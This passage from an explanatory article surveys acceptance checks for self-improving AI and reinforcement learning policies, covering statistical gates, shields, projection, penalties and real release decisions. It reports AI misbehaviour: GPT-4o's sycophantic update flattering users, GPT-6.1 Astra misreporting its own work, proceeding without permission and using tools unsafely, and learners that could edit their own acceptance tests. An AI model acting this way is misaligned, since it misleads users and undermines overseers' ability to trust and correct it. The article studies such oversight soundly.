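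If the candidate's true failure rate is only 3%, the money tends to grow, and it reaches 20 units after about 610 trials on average. With a budget share of 0.05%, the threshold is 2,000 units, and reaching it takes about 1,560 trials on average. An unlucky good candidate may take longer, so the operator needs to set a maximum number of trials after which the check rejects the candidate.

PACE, ZayxShawn's proposed procedure, uses a similar game to decide whether a candidate beats the current version. Both versions attempt the same tasks, and a task counts only if exactly one of them solves it. The money grows by 50% when the candidate wins and shrinks by 50% when it loses. Eight straight wins are enough to pass 20 units, but one loss raises the number of wins needed to ten.

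ZayxShawn tested PACE by planting a harmful instruction in the agent's prompt, so that removing it was a known improvement. Over five runs with each of two models, the greedy rule adopted about three edits per run, of which 30% to 42% were false. PACE adopted only the real improvement in every run, with about 18% fewer evaluations. A conventional test with a fixed number of paired questions made equally good decisions here, so the e-value's advantage was stopping early. When the available gain was smaller, at 18 percentage points, PACE achieved 14 points.

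### Which error to limit

PACE limits the error for each candidate separately. The *Statistical Gödel Machine* (SGM) of Wu and colleagues limits the chance of any error in the whole run. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. SGM replaces the proof with a statistical test and gives each test a share of a risk budget. A third procedure, TRUST, limits the proportion of accepted updates that are bad. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) introduced it in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* because they found limiting the chance of any error too restrictive.

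| Procedure | Limit, with the settings used in experiments | If 100 candidates in a row are bad |
|---|---|---|
| PACE | 5% chance of accepting each bad candidate | Up to five false acceptances on average |
| SGM | 5% chance of any false acceptance in the run | At most a 5% chance of one or more |
| TRUST | 30% expected share of bad updates among those accepted | At most a 30% chance of one or more |

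For PACE and SGM, "bad" in the table means no better than the current version, so accepting an update with no effect counts as an error. For TRUST, it means worse by at least a tolerated loss, which was 10 percentage points in the experiments. All three test for improvement in a score. To enforce a separate safety constraint, the operator would have to run the same kind of test on failures.

Wu and colleagues compared the first two kinds of limit in simulations of 40 rounds, with 2,000 runs per setting. In one simulation, a program tuned a numerical integration method. Adopting every change that looked better in a quick screening led to at least one false acceptance in 76.5% of runs. SGM made no false acceptances, but it used about nine times as many evaluations and solved only slightly more tasks (77.7% against 75.8%). A plain 5% test for each candidate also made no false acceptances and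 used fewer evaluations than SGM.

In the other simulation, SGM made a false acceptance in 0.15% to 0.20% of runs, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% for the separate 5% tests. Nearly all of the difference came from updates with no effect, and SGM missed more of the useful updates. In these experiments, the limit on error over the whole run added very little safety. It would matter more where a single bad update can injure someone, or where many candidates lie just beyond the safety limit.

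The same paper includes a short test on neural network weights, in which an image classifier was trained further in two rounds, each producing one candidate. The first candidate was 11.9 percentage points more accurate than its predecessor on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool of images, and SGM accepted it. The second scored 0.4 points higher than its predecessor on the images used to select it. On the separate pool, however, it corrected its predecessor's errors 401 times and made new errors 405 times, so SGM kept the earlier weights. Two decisions are too few to estimate an error rate, but the second illustrates why the data used to select a candidate shouldn't also be used to decide whether to accept it.

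### The TRUST procedure

TRUST gives each round an allowance αₜ, and accepts the candidate if its e-value reaches 1/αₜ. The allowance depends on the remaining budget Bₜ, the fraction ρₜ of it that the round may spend, and the number R of updates accepted so far:

$$\alpha_t=\rho_t\,B_t\,(R+1),\qquad B_{t+1}=B_t-\frac{\alpha_t}{R+1}$$

αₜ also has a cap. If a budget of 30% is divided equally over 30 rounds, each round uses one percentage point. The first candidate has an allowance of 1% and must reach an e-value of 100. After four acceptances, the same percentage point gives the next candidate an allowance of 5%, and the threshold is 20. A bad update makes up a smaller share of five accepted updates than of one, so TRUST can use a less demanding test and avoid the steady tightening that affects SGM.

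A language model uses the history to suggest allocating more of the budget to promising candidates and less to doubtful ones. Its suggestions can waste the budget but can't exceed it, so the proof doesn't depend on them being right.

TRUST also corrects for reused test questions by requiring a higher score when a question is likely to have appeared in an earlier round. The operator chooses the size of this correction, and the guarantee depends on it being large enough to cover the bias. The correction in the main experiments amounted to assuming that reuse makes a bad candidate look at most two percentage points better than it is. Gao and colleagues say they have no way to determine the right value from data. In one setting, the share of wrongly accepted updates was 23% with no correction, 10% with the standard one and zero with a correction three times as large.

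The experiments tested two language models on two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark, with five runs for each pairing of model and benchmark. Each loop had 200 questions for its checks, and 300 separate questions measured the true effect of every update. TRUST changed the agents' prompts, memory, tools and workflows but not any model's weights, so its results are not evidence about reinforcement learning policies, whose updates may behave differently.

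On average, 45.59% of the updates accepted by the greedy rule failed to improve the score on the separate questions, compared with 2.78% for TRUST. TRUST's measured result is much better than its proved limit, which allows an expected 30% of accepted updates to be worse by 10 points or more. A loop could also accept three updates that each lose 9 points without any of them counting against that limit, which is another example of bio-creep. No such decline occurred in the tests, where the largest average fall from an earlier peak in any setting was 0.27 points.

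The final scores differed much less than the error rates. Averaged over the six settings, TRUST gained 24.8 percentage points, the greedy rule 23.6 and PACE 22.4. The greedy rule did better than TRUST in two settings, so its wrong acceptances must often have done little harm or been outweighed by good ones. PACE was at least as reliable as TRUST. The reported averages and standard errors imply that PACE made a wrong acceptance in one of its 30 runs and TRUST in two.

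One version of SGM adopted no updates in any run, and the other adopted three in total, partly because of the tests that Gao and colleagues paired with SGM. If 30 rounds share a 5% budget equally, a Hoeffding test on all 200 questions accepts only candidates that appear at least 25 percentage points better. As with the robot's checks, a more sensitive test could recover some of the lost improvements without a larger budget.

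### Acceptance rules that the learner cannot edit

All these limits fail if the learning system can change the test, the data or the record of what it has spent. Wu and colleagues therefore assume a protected layer that candidates can neither bypass nor rewrite. Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, proposes to check the acceptance rules themselves by machine. In Soni's design, a learner may adopt a change only under five conditions:

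- The change brings a strict, verified gain and has survived deliberate attacks.
- The learner has not edited the acceptance criteria.
- The system can undo the change in a single step.
- The tests include fresh ones.
- The gain is in externally verified correctness, and the model's own confidence doesn't count.

A program checks all 72 combinations of inputs that the acceptance rule can receive in a simplified model and finds that none leads to an adoption that breaks a condition. To test whether the program can detect violations, Soni also wrote five deliberately faulty versions of the rule, one for each condition, and the program caught all five.

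In a trial with a small language model, the loop raised accuracy on held-out questions from 20% to 70%. It rejected one candidate that had only become more confident and another that had become less accurate. This was a single run, and its author graded it. The exhaustive check covers a small model of the rule's logic, and Soni notes that the running code could differ from that model.

Even a perfectly implemented rule of this kind can accept a change that only appears to be an improvement. The proof guarantees that the system adopts a change only when the input is labeled "verified gain", but not that the gain is real. If "verified" means a higher score on 40 questions, the rule will accept the same chance improvements as the greedy rule. Machine-checked rules protect a risk budget from tampering, but the budget still has to limit measurement errors.

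An earlier part of Soni's system lets the learner tighten its own safety policy automatically but requires a person to approve any loosening. The delivery robot's learner, for example, could lower the permitted failure rate from 5% to 4% but could not raise it without approval. This blocks the most obvious way to get around the constraint, but tightening can also be unsafe. On the icy paths, the 5% limit already blocks a safer replacement, and a stricter limit would block more.

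## Comparison with shielding and other safe reinforcement learning methods

A constraint oracle checks a whole policy before the system adopts it, whereas a *shield* blocks or replaces single actions while the policy runs. Other methods replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, or penalize violations during learning.

### Calculating the permitted actions

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues build a shield from a safety rule and an *abstraction*, a simplified model of what can happen after each action. The rule is written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, such as "never enter a crossing while a vehicle is on it". An algorithm combines the rule and the abstraction to work out which actions are permitted in each state.

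It isn't enough to ban actions that cause an immediate crash, because the robot may already be going too fast to stop. Suppose the delivery robot drives towards a wall along a path of squares, at a speed of 0 to 3 squares per step. At each step it can brake, hold or accelerate, which changes its speed by at most one, and it then moves at the new speed. The calculation runs backwards from the crash:

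1. Mark a state as lost if every action hits the wall at once. At speed 3 with one free square ahead, even braking carries the robot two squares.
2. Mark a state as lost if every action leads to a crash or to a lost state. At speed 3 with two free squares, braking leaves the robot at speed 2 with no free squares, which is a lost state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it marks no new states.
4. In each remaining state, permit only the actions that lead to another remaining state.

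If the robot is moving at speed 2 with three free squares before the wall, accelerating would not cause an immediate collision, but it would leave the robot at speed 3 with no room to stop. The shield therefore blocks acceleration but lets the robot hold its speed or brake. If the model includes pedestrians, the algorithm treats them as opponents and permits an action only if the robot can stay safe whatever they do.

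A shield can give the policy a list of permitted actions to choose from, which is known as *masking*, or it can replace the policy's chosen action if it is unsafe. Either way, it should interfere as little as possible. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that a shield doesn't depend on the inner workings of the learning algorithm. A correct shield therefore stays correct after every update, and the operator can replace the policy repeatedly without using up a risk budget.

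In their experiments, shielded systems performed at least as well as unshielded ones, and in most cases the shield improved learning. They say the main drawback is that shielding needs at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe, and when. In 2021, Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues used a game emulator instead of a handwritten model. They defined 42 safety properties for 31 Atari games and found that the best available agents broke most of them. Their shield, which searches a limited number of steps ahead in the emulator, made the agents safer overall. But limited look-ahead can miss a danger. For example, a shield that looked only one step ahead would have allowed the robot's fatal acceleration.

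*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) extended shielding to uncertain environments where sometimes no action is free of risk. A low risk at each step does not ensure a low risk over a whole run, since a 0.1% chance of failure per step adds up to about 26% over 300 steps. Researchers are still working on shields that guarantee a limit on total risk, as in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026).

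### Projection onto the nearest safe action

Speed and steering angle can take any value in a range, so a shield for them can't simply list the permitted actions. It can instead apply *projection*, which replaces a proposed action a with the closest safe one:

$$a_{\text{safe}}=\arg\min_{a'}\|a'-a\|^2\quad\text{subject to } a'\in\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$$

An action is safe in state s if the system can still stay safe indefinitely after taking it, as in the wall example. The set of safe actions usually has to be convex, meaning that it has no gaps or dents. If the robot can pass an obstacle on either side but cannot drive straight on, the safe steering angles form two separate ranges, and driving straight on may be equally close to both. Designers usually use only a convex part of the safe set, which rules out some safe actions.

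In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey and benchmark, Hanna Krasowski and colleagues compared several ways of correcting actions, including masking, projection, switching to a fail-safe action, and drawing a random safe action. They also varied what the learning algorithm recorded after a correction, which could be the action it had proposed, the action the system took, or either of these with a penalty for needing correction. Some projection variants had learning problems, which later work explained.

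*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) attributes such problems to *action aliasing*, in which projection maps different proposed actions to the same safe action. If the robot's speed limit near a crossing is 0.8 metres per second, projection changes proposed speeds of 1.0 and 2.0 to 0.8. Both proposals earn the same reward, so the learning algorithm gets no signal that 1.0 is the better one.

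The designer can treat projection as part of the environment, so that the learning algorithm receives only the results of its proposals, or as part of the policy, so that the algorithm also calculates how changing a proposal would change the corrected action. If the proposed speed is 1.0, changing it slightly does not change the corrected speed, so the calculation does not show which way to adjust the proposal.

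Markgraf and colleagues proved that the best achievable reward is the same whether projection is in the environment or in the policy. They compared the two designs on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering around obstacles, and managing a building's energy use. They trained each method seven times and evaluated the runs on ten random seeds. With A2C, whose policy samples actions from a learned distribution, the two designs gave identical results, as the theory predicts. With TD3, whose policy always picks the same action in a given state, projection in the environment did clearly better on three tasks and slightly worse on the pendulum. Several runs with projection in the policy never converged.

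A penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and corrected actions restores the missing signal. After adding penalties to both designs, Markgraf and colleagues found that one of two improved versions of projection in the policy always matched or beat projection in the environment, but it needed 3 to 12 times as much computing time. Their main results show only the best of four penalty strengths for each method, so a user who must choose the strength in advance may do worse. Both designs project every action before the system takes it, so the experiment compares how well they learn rather than how safe they are.

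### Penalties with an adjustable price

Penalty methods don't block anything. They subtract a price for each unit of cost above the limit d, and the learning algorithm maximises

$$J(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big)$$

The price λ is a *Lagrange multiplier*. After each round of learning, the algorithm updates it according to the measured cost Ĵ_C:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(\hat J_C-d)\big)$$

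where η sets how fast the price changes. The price rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under.

Suppose the robot's courtyard route saves time worth 0.04 units of reward per run but raises the failure rate from 4% to 6%. The extra failures add a penalty of 0.02λ, so the algorithm chooses the courtyard until the penalty weight λ reaches 2. If λ starts at 1 and the step size η is 5, each round at 6% raises λ by 0.05, and the robot exceeds its 5% failure limit for about 20 rounds. λ then stays near 2, and the robot alternates between the two routes. Its average failure rate is close to 5%, but about half of its policies exceed the limit.

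The penalty method tested by Mestres and colleagues had the same weakness, and far fewer of its policies than CPO's met the limit. The advantage of a penalty is that it needs only a numerical cost for each step, not a model of the environment.

### The methods side by side

| | Policy check | Shield | Projection | Adjustable penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it inspects | A whole candidate policy | Each proposed action | Each proposed action | The measured cost of recent behaviour |
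| When | Before adoption | At every step, in training and use | At every step, in training and use | After each round of training |
| Needed beforehand | Old data, safe trials, a simulator or a formal model, depending on the check | A safety rule and a model of which actions lead to danger | The same, with a safe set simple enough for finding the nearest point | A numerical cost |
| Guarantee during training | Limits the chance of adopting a bad policy, but trials can still cause harm | No violations if the model is correct | No violations if the safe set is correct | None |
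| Guarantee in use | The constraint holds, with a stated confidence or within a proof's assumptions | No violations while a correct shield is running | No violations while a correct projection is running | None |
| Running cost | A new check for each candidate, nothing in use | A lookup or a search at every step | A small optimisation problem at every step | Very little |
| Typical failure | Misses rare dangers, or tests under the wrong conditions | An incomplete model, or a policy that relies on the shield | The same, plus a weak learning signal | Policies that repeatedly exceed the limit |

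The entries for shields and projection apply to versions built from a correct model. A shield that learns from experience has no such guarantee.

### A rare error, and a hidden one

A robot policy might keep driving when a child runs out from behind a parked van, a situation that occurs once in 1,000 runs. If the policy fails in another 3% of runs for other reasons, its total failure rate is 3.1%, and the 1,000-trial check accepts it more than 90% of the time. Accepting it is correct because the constraint allows failures in 5% of runs. But a fleet that makes 100,000 runs a year would still encounter this situation about 100 times a year.

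A correct shield prevents the collision, however rare the situation is. If the rule requires the robot to be able to stop within the space it can see, the engineer doesn't have to anticipate children or vans specifically. But the shield depends on accurate inputs, so it would fail if the scanner missed a glass door, just as a formal proof would.

Suppose a policy often tries to drive a robot through gaps that are too narrow. With a shield, it completes 1,000 trials without a collision, but the shield steps in during 180 of them. An oracle that counts only collisions accepts the policy. If two thirds of those 180 trials would otherwise have ended in a collision, the policy would collide in 12% of trials without the shield. These collisions could occur if the operator copied the policy to a cheaper robot with no shield, or if a software fault disabled the shield.

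Shielded training can produce policies that still depend on the shield for safety. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding for POMDPs*, which studied robots and other systems that observe only part of their surroundings, found that exploration was safe only with the shield in place. In a small quadrotor example from Markgraf and colleagues, the policy was still proposing unsafe actions after 50 updates with projection in the environment, although the best action was safe.

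A shield also can't ensure that a robot is useful. A robot that stops whenever a person comes near never hits anyone, but it may stand in a busy passage until someone fetches it. Needing to be fetched counts as a failure under the operator's 5% limit, and a check on whole runs would detect it.

### Building a shield without a safety rule

Many shields need a "safety oracle" that can correctly label any state as safe or unsafe. Pflueger and Everett (2025), in *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control*, replace it with a simulator and the assumption that a system can never leave an unsafe state, just as a broken robot stays broken. So if the robot can get from a new state back to a safe one, the new state must also be safe.

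The SAVMPC shield simulates each proposed action and searches for a sequence of actions that leads back to the previous state. If it finds one, the system takes the proposed action. Otherwise the policy proposes another action, and after a fixed number of failed attempts the shield ends the episode.

Pflueger and Everett tested SAVMPC with PPO, the learning algorithm from the automated driving comparison. They also tested a shield that had the true safety rule, and two earlier methods that learn during training whether the system can return to an earlier state. The tasks were balancing a pole on a cart and driving to a goal past a sinkhole. The table gives averages over ten seeds.

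| Method | Cart and pole: reward | Episodes with a violation | Sinkhole: reward | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no shield | 542 | 77.3% | 959 | 4.6% |
| Reversibility Aware Control (learned) | 539 | 35.1% | 968 | 4.0% |
| Leave No Trace (learned) | 120 | 58.5% | 376 | 6.1% |
| PPO, shield with the true rule | 538 | 0% | 782 | 0% |
| PPO, SAVMPC shield | 534 | 0% | 843 | 0% |

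Both shields prevented every violation. On the cart this barely reduced the reward, but at the sinkhole SAVMPC's reward was 12% lower than unshielded PPO's. SAVMPC's lead over the shield with the true rule is smaller than the variation between runs, so it isn't good evidence that the approximate shield is better. The learned methods kept breaking the constraint because they had to make mistakes before they could predict them.

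SAVMPC also makes false rejections. It accepts a return path that ends within a set distance of the previous state, since an exact return is hard to find. In a separate test of two such distances, a simulated robot moved at random among 15 obstacles for 300,000 journeys of ten steps. With the stricter distance, SAVMPC's results differed from the true rule in 264,064 of up to 3 million checks, or almost 9%. With a distance twice as large, they differed in 27,974, or about 1%. Every difference was a safe state treated as unsafe.

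The logical argument covers only an exact return, so allowing a larger distance from the original state makes it easier to accept an unsafe state by mistake. The shield also predicted the results of actions using the simulated world's own rules, so the experiments didn't test it with an inaccurate simulator. Some safe actions are also irreversible. The delivery robot can't take back a parcel it has handed over, so a strict version of this shield would never let it finish a delivery.

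### Scrivens's shield-style gate

Scrivens compared three gates named after safe reinforcement learning methods by testing each on 200 random changes to the simulated point robot's controller. The CPO-style gate estimated the cost from simulated journeys. The Lyapunov-style gate used a *Lyapunov function*, a measure of how far a system is from a stable state. The shield-style gate rejected any change that led to a violation in simulation.

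Scrivens ran each gate with partial simulations and again with full access to the simulation that defined "safe". Dividing the reported totals by 200 gives these average acceptance rates:

| Gate | Partial: unsafe changes accepted | Partial: safe changes accepted | Full: unsafe changes accepted | Full: safe changes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO-style | 8.5% | 24.5% | 0% | 18.5% |
| Lyapunov-style | 17% | 54% | 26% | 18.5% |
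| Shield-style | 27% | 73% | 0% | 39% |

Only about 19% of the random changes are safe, so roughly 60% of the changes that the shield-style gate accepted with partial simulations would have been unsafe. Scrivens concludes that all three approaches fail unless they can run the full simulation.

Scrivens's gate is a constraint oracle that uses trials to accept or reject a whole controller. A normal shield would instead let the system adopt the bad controller and override its actions near an obstacle. Such a shield should be fairly easy to build in the point robot's simple world. The CPO-style gate likewise judges random changes, whereas CPO chooses its own updates to stay within the limit. The results are evidence that short simulations miss violations, but they don't show that shielding or CPO fails, because the experiment tests neither method in its usual form.

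### Using a shield during trials

Testing a bad candidate may hurt someone. This is one of the main problems with trials, and a shield can solve it. The operator runs the trials with the shield on and records every intervention as well as every failure. What the oracle should count depends on whether the shield will stay on after the trials.

If the policy will run with the shield, the oracle can evaluate the two as one system and count only failures, including those the shield doesn't prevent, such as getting stuck.

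If the shield will be removed, the oracle should treat a trial as bad if the robot failed *or* the shield stepped in. Until the first intervention, a shielded robot does exactly what it would have done alone. A run with no intervention and no failure would have gone just as well without the shield, so

$$P(\text{failure without the shield})\;\le\;P(\text{failure or intervention with the shield})$$

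The usual test then applies to the number of bad trials. With a 5% limit and 1,000 trials, the oracle can accept a policy with up to 38 bad trials and would firmly reject the policy with 180. The inequality holds even if the shield is incorrect, but the trials may then be unsafe.

This check can be very strict, because many of the actions a shield blocks are harmless. If a shield wrongly blocks 1% of a good policy's actions, it will block at least one action in 63% of 100-step runs, and the oracle will reject the policy. The method needs a precise shield, or a policy that has learned to stay far from the shield's limits.

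Training can encourage such a policy. Penalties for interventions are one option, and another is to switch the shield off gradually while the policy learns to imitate it. Dey, Dasgupta and Dey (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Phasic Safety Oriented Policy Optimization*, alternate between three phases:

1. The system explores behind a shield that learns from past failures. When the shield blocks an action, the policy proposes another. If none passes after a set number of tries, the system takes the first one anyway.
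2. PPO updates the policy to collect more reward.
3. A second policy learns from the blocked and failed actions, and the main policy copies it in the states where those actions occurred.

The method, called PSPO, had fewer failures in training than ordinary PPO with a penalty for violations, on all four simulated tasks.

| Task | Failed episodes, PPO | Failed episodes, PSPO |
|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 813 of 1,510 (54%) | 715 of 1,408 (51%) |
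| Inverted pendulum | 1,807 of 2,120 (85%) | 1,505 of 1,823 (83%) |
| Lunar lander, on/off engines | 552 of 1,108 (50%) | 421 of 1,144 (37%) |
| Lunar lander, variable thrust | 591 of 1,417 (42%) | 263 of 1,099 (24%) |

The failure rates are still very high because the shield starts with no information about what is dangerous. Pflueger and Everett's results for learned methods suggest that this is a general problem.

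It is also unclear how much the shield contributed. It blocks an action only if the predicted probability of danger exceeds a threshold, which Dey and colleagues list as 1.00 for the cart and the variable-thrust lander. A probability can't exceed 1, so on a literal reading the shield blocked nothing in these two tasks. Under the slightly different rule described in their text, the shield could block an action whose predicted probability of danger is exactly 1. Either way, much of the large improvement on the variable-thrust lander may have come from the third phase, in which the policy also learns from actual failures.

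PSPO adopts the result of every round without checking it. An operator could add a check after the third phase by running trials with the shield on. If the final policy has to work without the shield, the operator could also count how often the shield intervenes during those trials.

### Which conditions favour which method

A shield is the best choice when one wrong action can cause severe harm, engineers can model how that happens, and the shield can run for as long as the policy does. Preventing a robot from hitting a fixed obstacle is a good example. Projection suits the same problems when actions are continuous and there is time to solve an optimisation problem at every step.

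Penalties are most useful when the policy is trained in a simulator, where violations do no harm, and when nobody has a model of which actions are unsafe. The finished policy still needs a check before use, because the penalty leaves it close to the limit and possibly over it.

Policy checks are better suited than shielding to constraints on whole runs, such as a maximum share of late deliveries, where no single action causes a violation. They also suit devices that can't run a shield. The choice of check depends on the available evidence. If the operator has only a log, SPIBB can restrict changes to well-documented actions, and if there is a finite list of forbidden actions, SafeAdapt can certify a region of policies in advance.

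Ice on the campus paths would undermine both a shield and a policy check. A shield built on a model of dry ground will let the robot drive too fast to stop in time, but an engineer who knows the braking distance on ice can correct the model and recalculate the permitted actions before the robot goes out. A policy check based on trials would need new runs in winter conditions, some of which might end in a collision.

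## Acceptance checks in real use

Few organisations publish the results of their acceptance checks. Some of the known cases involve a single update to one model, which can be accepted or rejected with a simple rule. Others involve releasing a new model or continuing a training run, where managers weigh many kinds of evidence rather than relying on a single threshold.

### Offers on commercial websites

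Marketing is a good setting for trying a statistical check because a bad policy loses clicks instead of injuring people, and a busy website logs thousands of episodes a day. Theocharous and colleagues, reporting on work at the software company Adobe, used data from two banks that showed each website visitor one of several offers. The first bank's campaign had 7 offers and about 200,000 visits, and the second's had 12 offers and 4 million visits. Some visitors got random offers throughout the campaign. Their visits, about 20,000 at the first bank and 250,000 at the second, are unusually good test data because every offer had a reasonable chance of appearing. Only about 5% of visits were repeat visits, so the method rarely had to multiply several importance weights.

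The group trained one policy for clicks per visit and another for clicks per visitor, and each did better on its own measure. A check that uses the wrong measure can reject the better policy. Suppose the current policy, A, gets 10 clicks from 100 people who each visit once. Policy B brings the same people back and gets 18 clicks over 300 visits. B gets 80% more clicks, but its rate per visit is 6% instead of 10%, so a rule that clicks per visit must not fall would reject it.

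For a Fortune 50 company, the group ran the whole loop from the 2015 algorithm in a simulator fitted to the company's website data. Each episode had up to 20 advertisements, and a new policy had to get at least as many clicks as the initial one, with 95% confidence. Theocharous and colleagues report that the bootstrap could guarantee an improvement from as few as 50 episodes. This is hard to trust because only about 0.38% of advertisements get a click when the policy picks them at random, so 50 episodes contain about four clicks, with about three in the test data. Their preferred version of the loop also reuses test episodes in later checks. They accept the resulting error because they expect the concentration inequality to be conservative enough to outweigh it, but the bootstrap lacks that extra margin.

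The clearest evidence that old data can mislead an acceptance check comes from a hotel and entertainment company's website. Researchers designed a new policy for the site and estimated its click rate from about 300,000 episodes logged over several days. The estimate began at 10%, fell almost to zero within days and then recovered, so a check that used only the early episodes would have accepted the policy based on a rate that did not last. Forecasting the rate as a time series reduced the typical prediction error from 3.6 to 2.5 percentage points, which is still large for a rate that never rose far above 10%.

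All of these tests evaluated the new policy on logged visits or in a simulator instead of on live customers. They are evidence that the checks can run on commercial data, but they don't show whether a company gained clicks after accepting a policy.

### BRIDGE and updates to clinical models

Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, a preprint from October, tests an acceptance rule on updates to predictive models, some of them clinical. These are model updates in general, such as a new decision threshold or a different choice of input variables, and not reinforcement learning policies. The rule works as follows:

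1. Divide the labelled data reserved for the decision into three parts, normally of 600 cases each.
2. Pick the best update on two parts and measure its gain over the current model on the third. Repeat until each part has served as the test.
3. Pool the three results, resample them 20,000 times, and accept if the lower 5% point of the gain is above a fixed margin.
4. After an acceptance, pick the update again using all three parts and adopt it. Otherwise keep the current model.

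Steps 2 and 3 separate choosing an update from judging it, but the last step may choose an update that was not judged in any of the three rounds. Strictly, the rule tests the method for choosing an update rather than the update itself.

Sunaryono scored every accepted update on data held out from the start, and counted an update as a *false improvement* if it did no better than the old model on that data. On 12 clinical tasks from 6 sources, 20.0% of the updates accepted by a naive rule, which takes any gain on the validation data, were false improvements, compared with 0% for BRIDGE. On the four other collections of tasks, the rate was between 12.5% and 25.6% for the naive rule and at most 1.7% for BRIDGE.

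On the real data, the 95% upper bounds on BRIDGE's rate range from 0.33% to 5.40%. The lowest presumably belongs to the clinical tasks, the only ones with a measured rate below 0.33%. By the usual formula for zero observed failures, a bound that low would take about 900 accepted updates. But repeated trials redraw their cases from the same 12 datasets, so the bound applies to these tasks and not to those at another hospital. Even 12 fully independent tasks with no failures would only rule out a rate above about 22%. Sunaryono therefore calls the real-data bounds conditional, and notes that the reduction on the clinical tasks is no longer statistically clear when the 6 sources are the unit of comparison.

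BRIDGE's strictness also makes it miss real improvements. When the naive rule accepted updates for a gain of half a percentage point or less, 38% to 64% of them were false improvements and the rest were real. A rule that requires a margin will reject most of the real ones too. This matters less if the main concern is bio-creep, the slow decline from many small bad updates, than if only small gains are available. The evaluation was retrospective, so no patient's care depended on the rule's decisions.

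### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then the main language model in OpenAI's ChatGPT. OpenAI updated it every few months with further training, including reinforcement learning. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes that had each looked beneficial on their own.

On 2 May 2025, OpenAI published a post-mortem describing the checks it had run before releasing a model update. Its standard tests of the model's behaviour looked good. People also seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with those of other users. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the measurements and released the update on 25 April. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive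 decisions, which researchers call *sycophancy*. OpenAI began restoring the earlier version on 28 April and wrote that the release had been the wrong call.

This was a false acceptance of a candidate policy, but sampling error didn't cause it. None of the tests that decided the release measured sycophancy, and the A/B test favoured it, since many people like an answer that agrees with them. Testing on ten times as many users would have made OpenAI more confident in the same mistake. The new training reward had the same bias as the A/B test, so training pushed the model towards behaviour that would do well in the test. The high-confidence safety test for RLHF would have caught the problem only if its cost model had counted flattery as harmful.

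The testers' doubts about this update were justified, but one case is not enough to establish that OpenAI should simply have trusted them, because testers may often feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine. OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and letting problems such as deception and unreliability block a launch even when the A/B results look good.

The update was easy to undo because the earlier model still existed and worked, but it was not easy to undo what users had already done on the updated model's advice.

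### Failures that appeared only during use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a later case involving a model that the company had trained to work on long tasks by itself. During limited internal use, staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, then turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

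Small risks per action add up over a long task, so short tests can easily miss them. The early stage of limited use served as a second check because it exposed employees to the model before the public. OpenAI could act on problems found at this stage because it could easily withdraw access.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model that was to follow GPT-6 Astra, which had come out earlier that month. OpenAI's published account, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), briefly lists the model as an example of holding one back when the company needs more time to meet its safety standards. More detail comes from a *Wall Street Journal* interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

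Jain said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, in that it did not always tell users the truth about what it had and had not done. Jain said it was also worse about going ahead with tasks without asking permission, and that it sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. OpenAI hopes to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning and use it for later versions of GPT-6. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as a normal part of business.

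OpenAI made this decision internally, and it applied to a whole release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for models with dangerous capabilities. The company's leaders, overseen by a board committee, approve or reject the recommendations.

The case is good evidence that a check on behaviour can stop a valuable product. OpenAI measured deception and unauthorised actions, which a satisfied user may never notice. These properties were closer to the harm it wanted to prevent than those it measured in April 2025, and it acted on the results.

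A single rejection is weak evidence of how accurate the check is. A comparison with GPT-6 Astra is a relative limit, like "no worse than now" for the delivery robot. Failing it means that the new model looked worse than GPT-6 Astra. It doesn't show that the new model was too dangerous to release or that GPT-6 Astra is safe. Without the scores and the number of test tasks, outsiders can't tell whether the drop was large or close to the noise. One rejection also gives no estimate of how many bad models pass the same tests.

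False rejections are also harder to discover than false acceptances. Sycophancy in GPT-4o came to light because people used the model, but nobody outside OpenAI used GPT-6.1 Astra, so nobody will find out if it would have been harmless. Public records of acceptance checks will therefore contain false acceptances that went badly enough to notice, and almost no proven false rejections, however common those are. A partial remedy is to run the check on models deliberately trained to deceive or to exceed their instructions, and count how many it rejects. Running it on models that have been used for a long time without known problems would give a rough rate of false rejection.

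If OpenAI produces the next candidate by retraining the base model until it passes the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, the developers will need new tests of the same properties to know whether the deception is gone or now occurs only in situations the old tests don't cover.

### Safety cases before training continues

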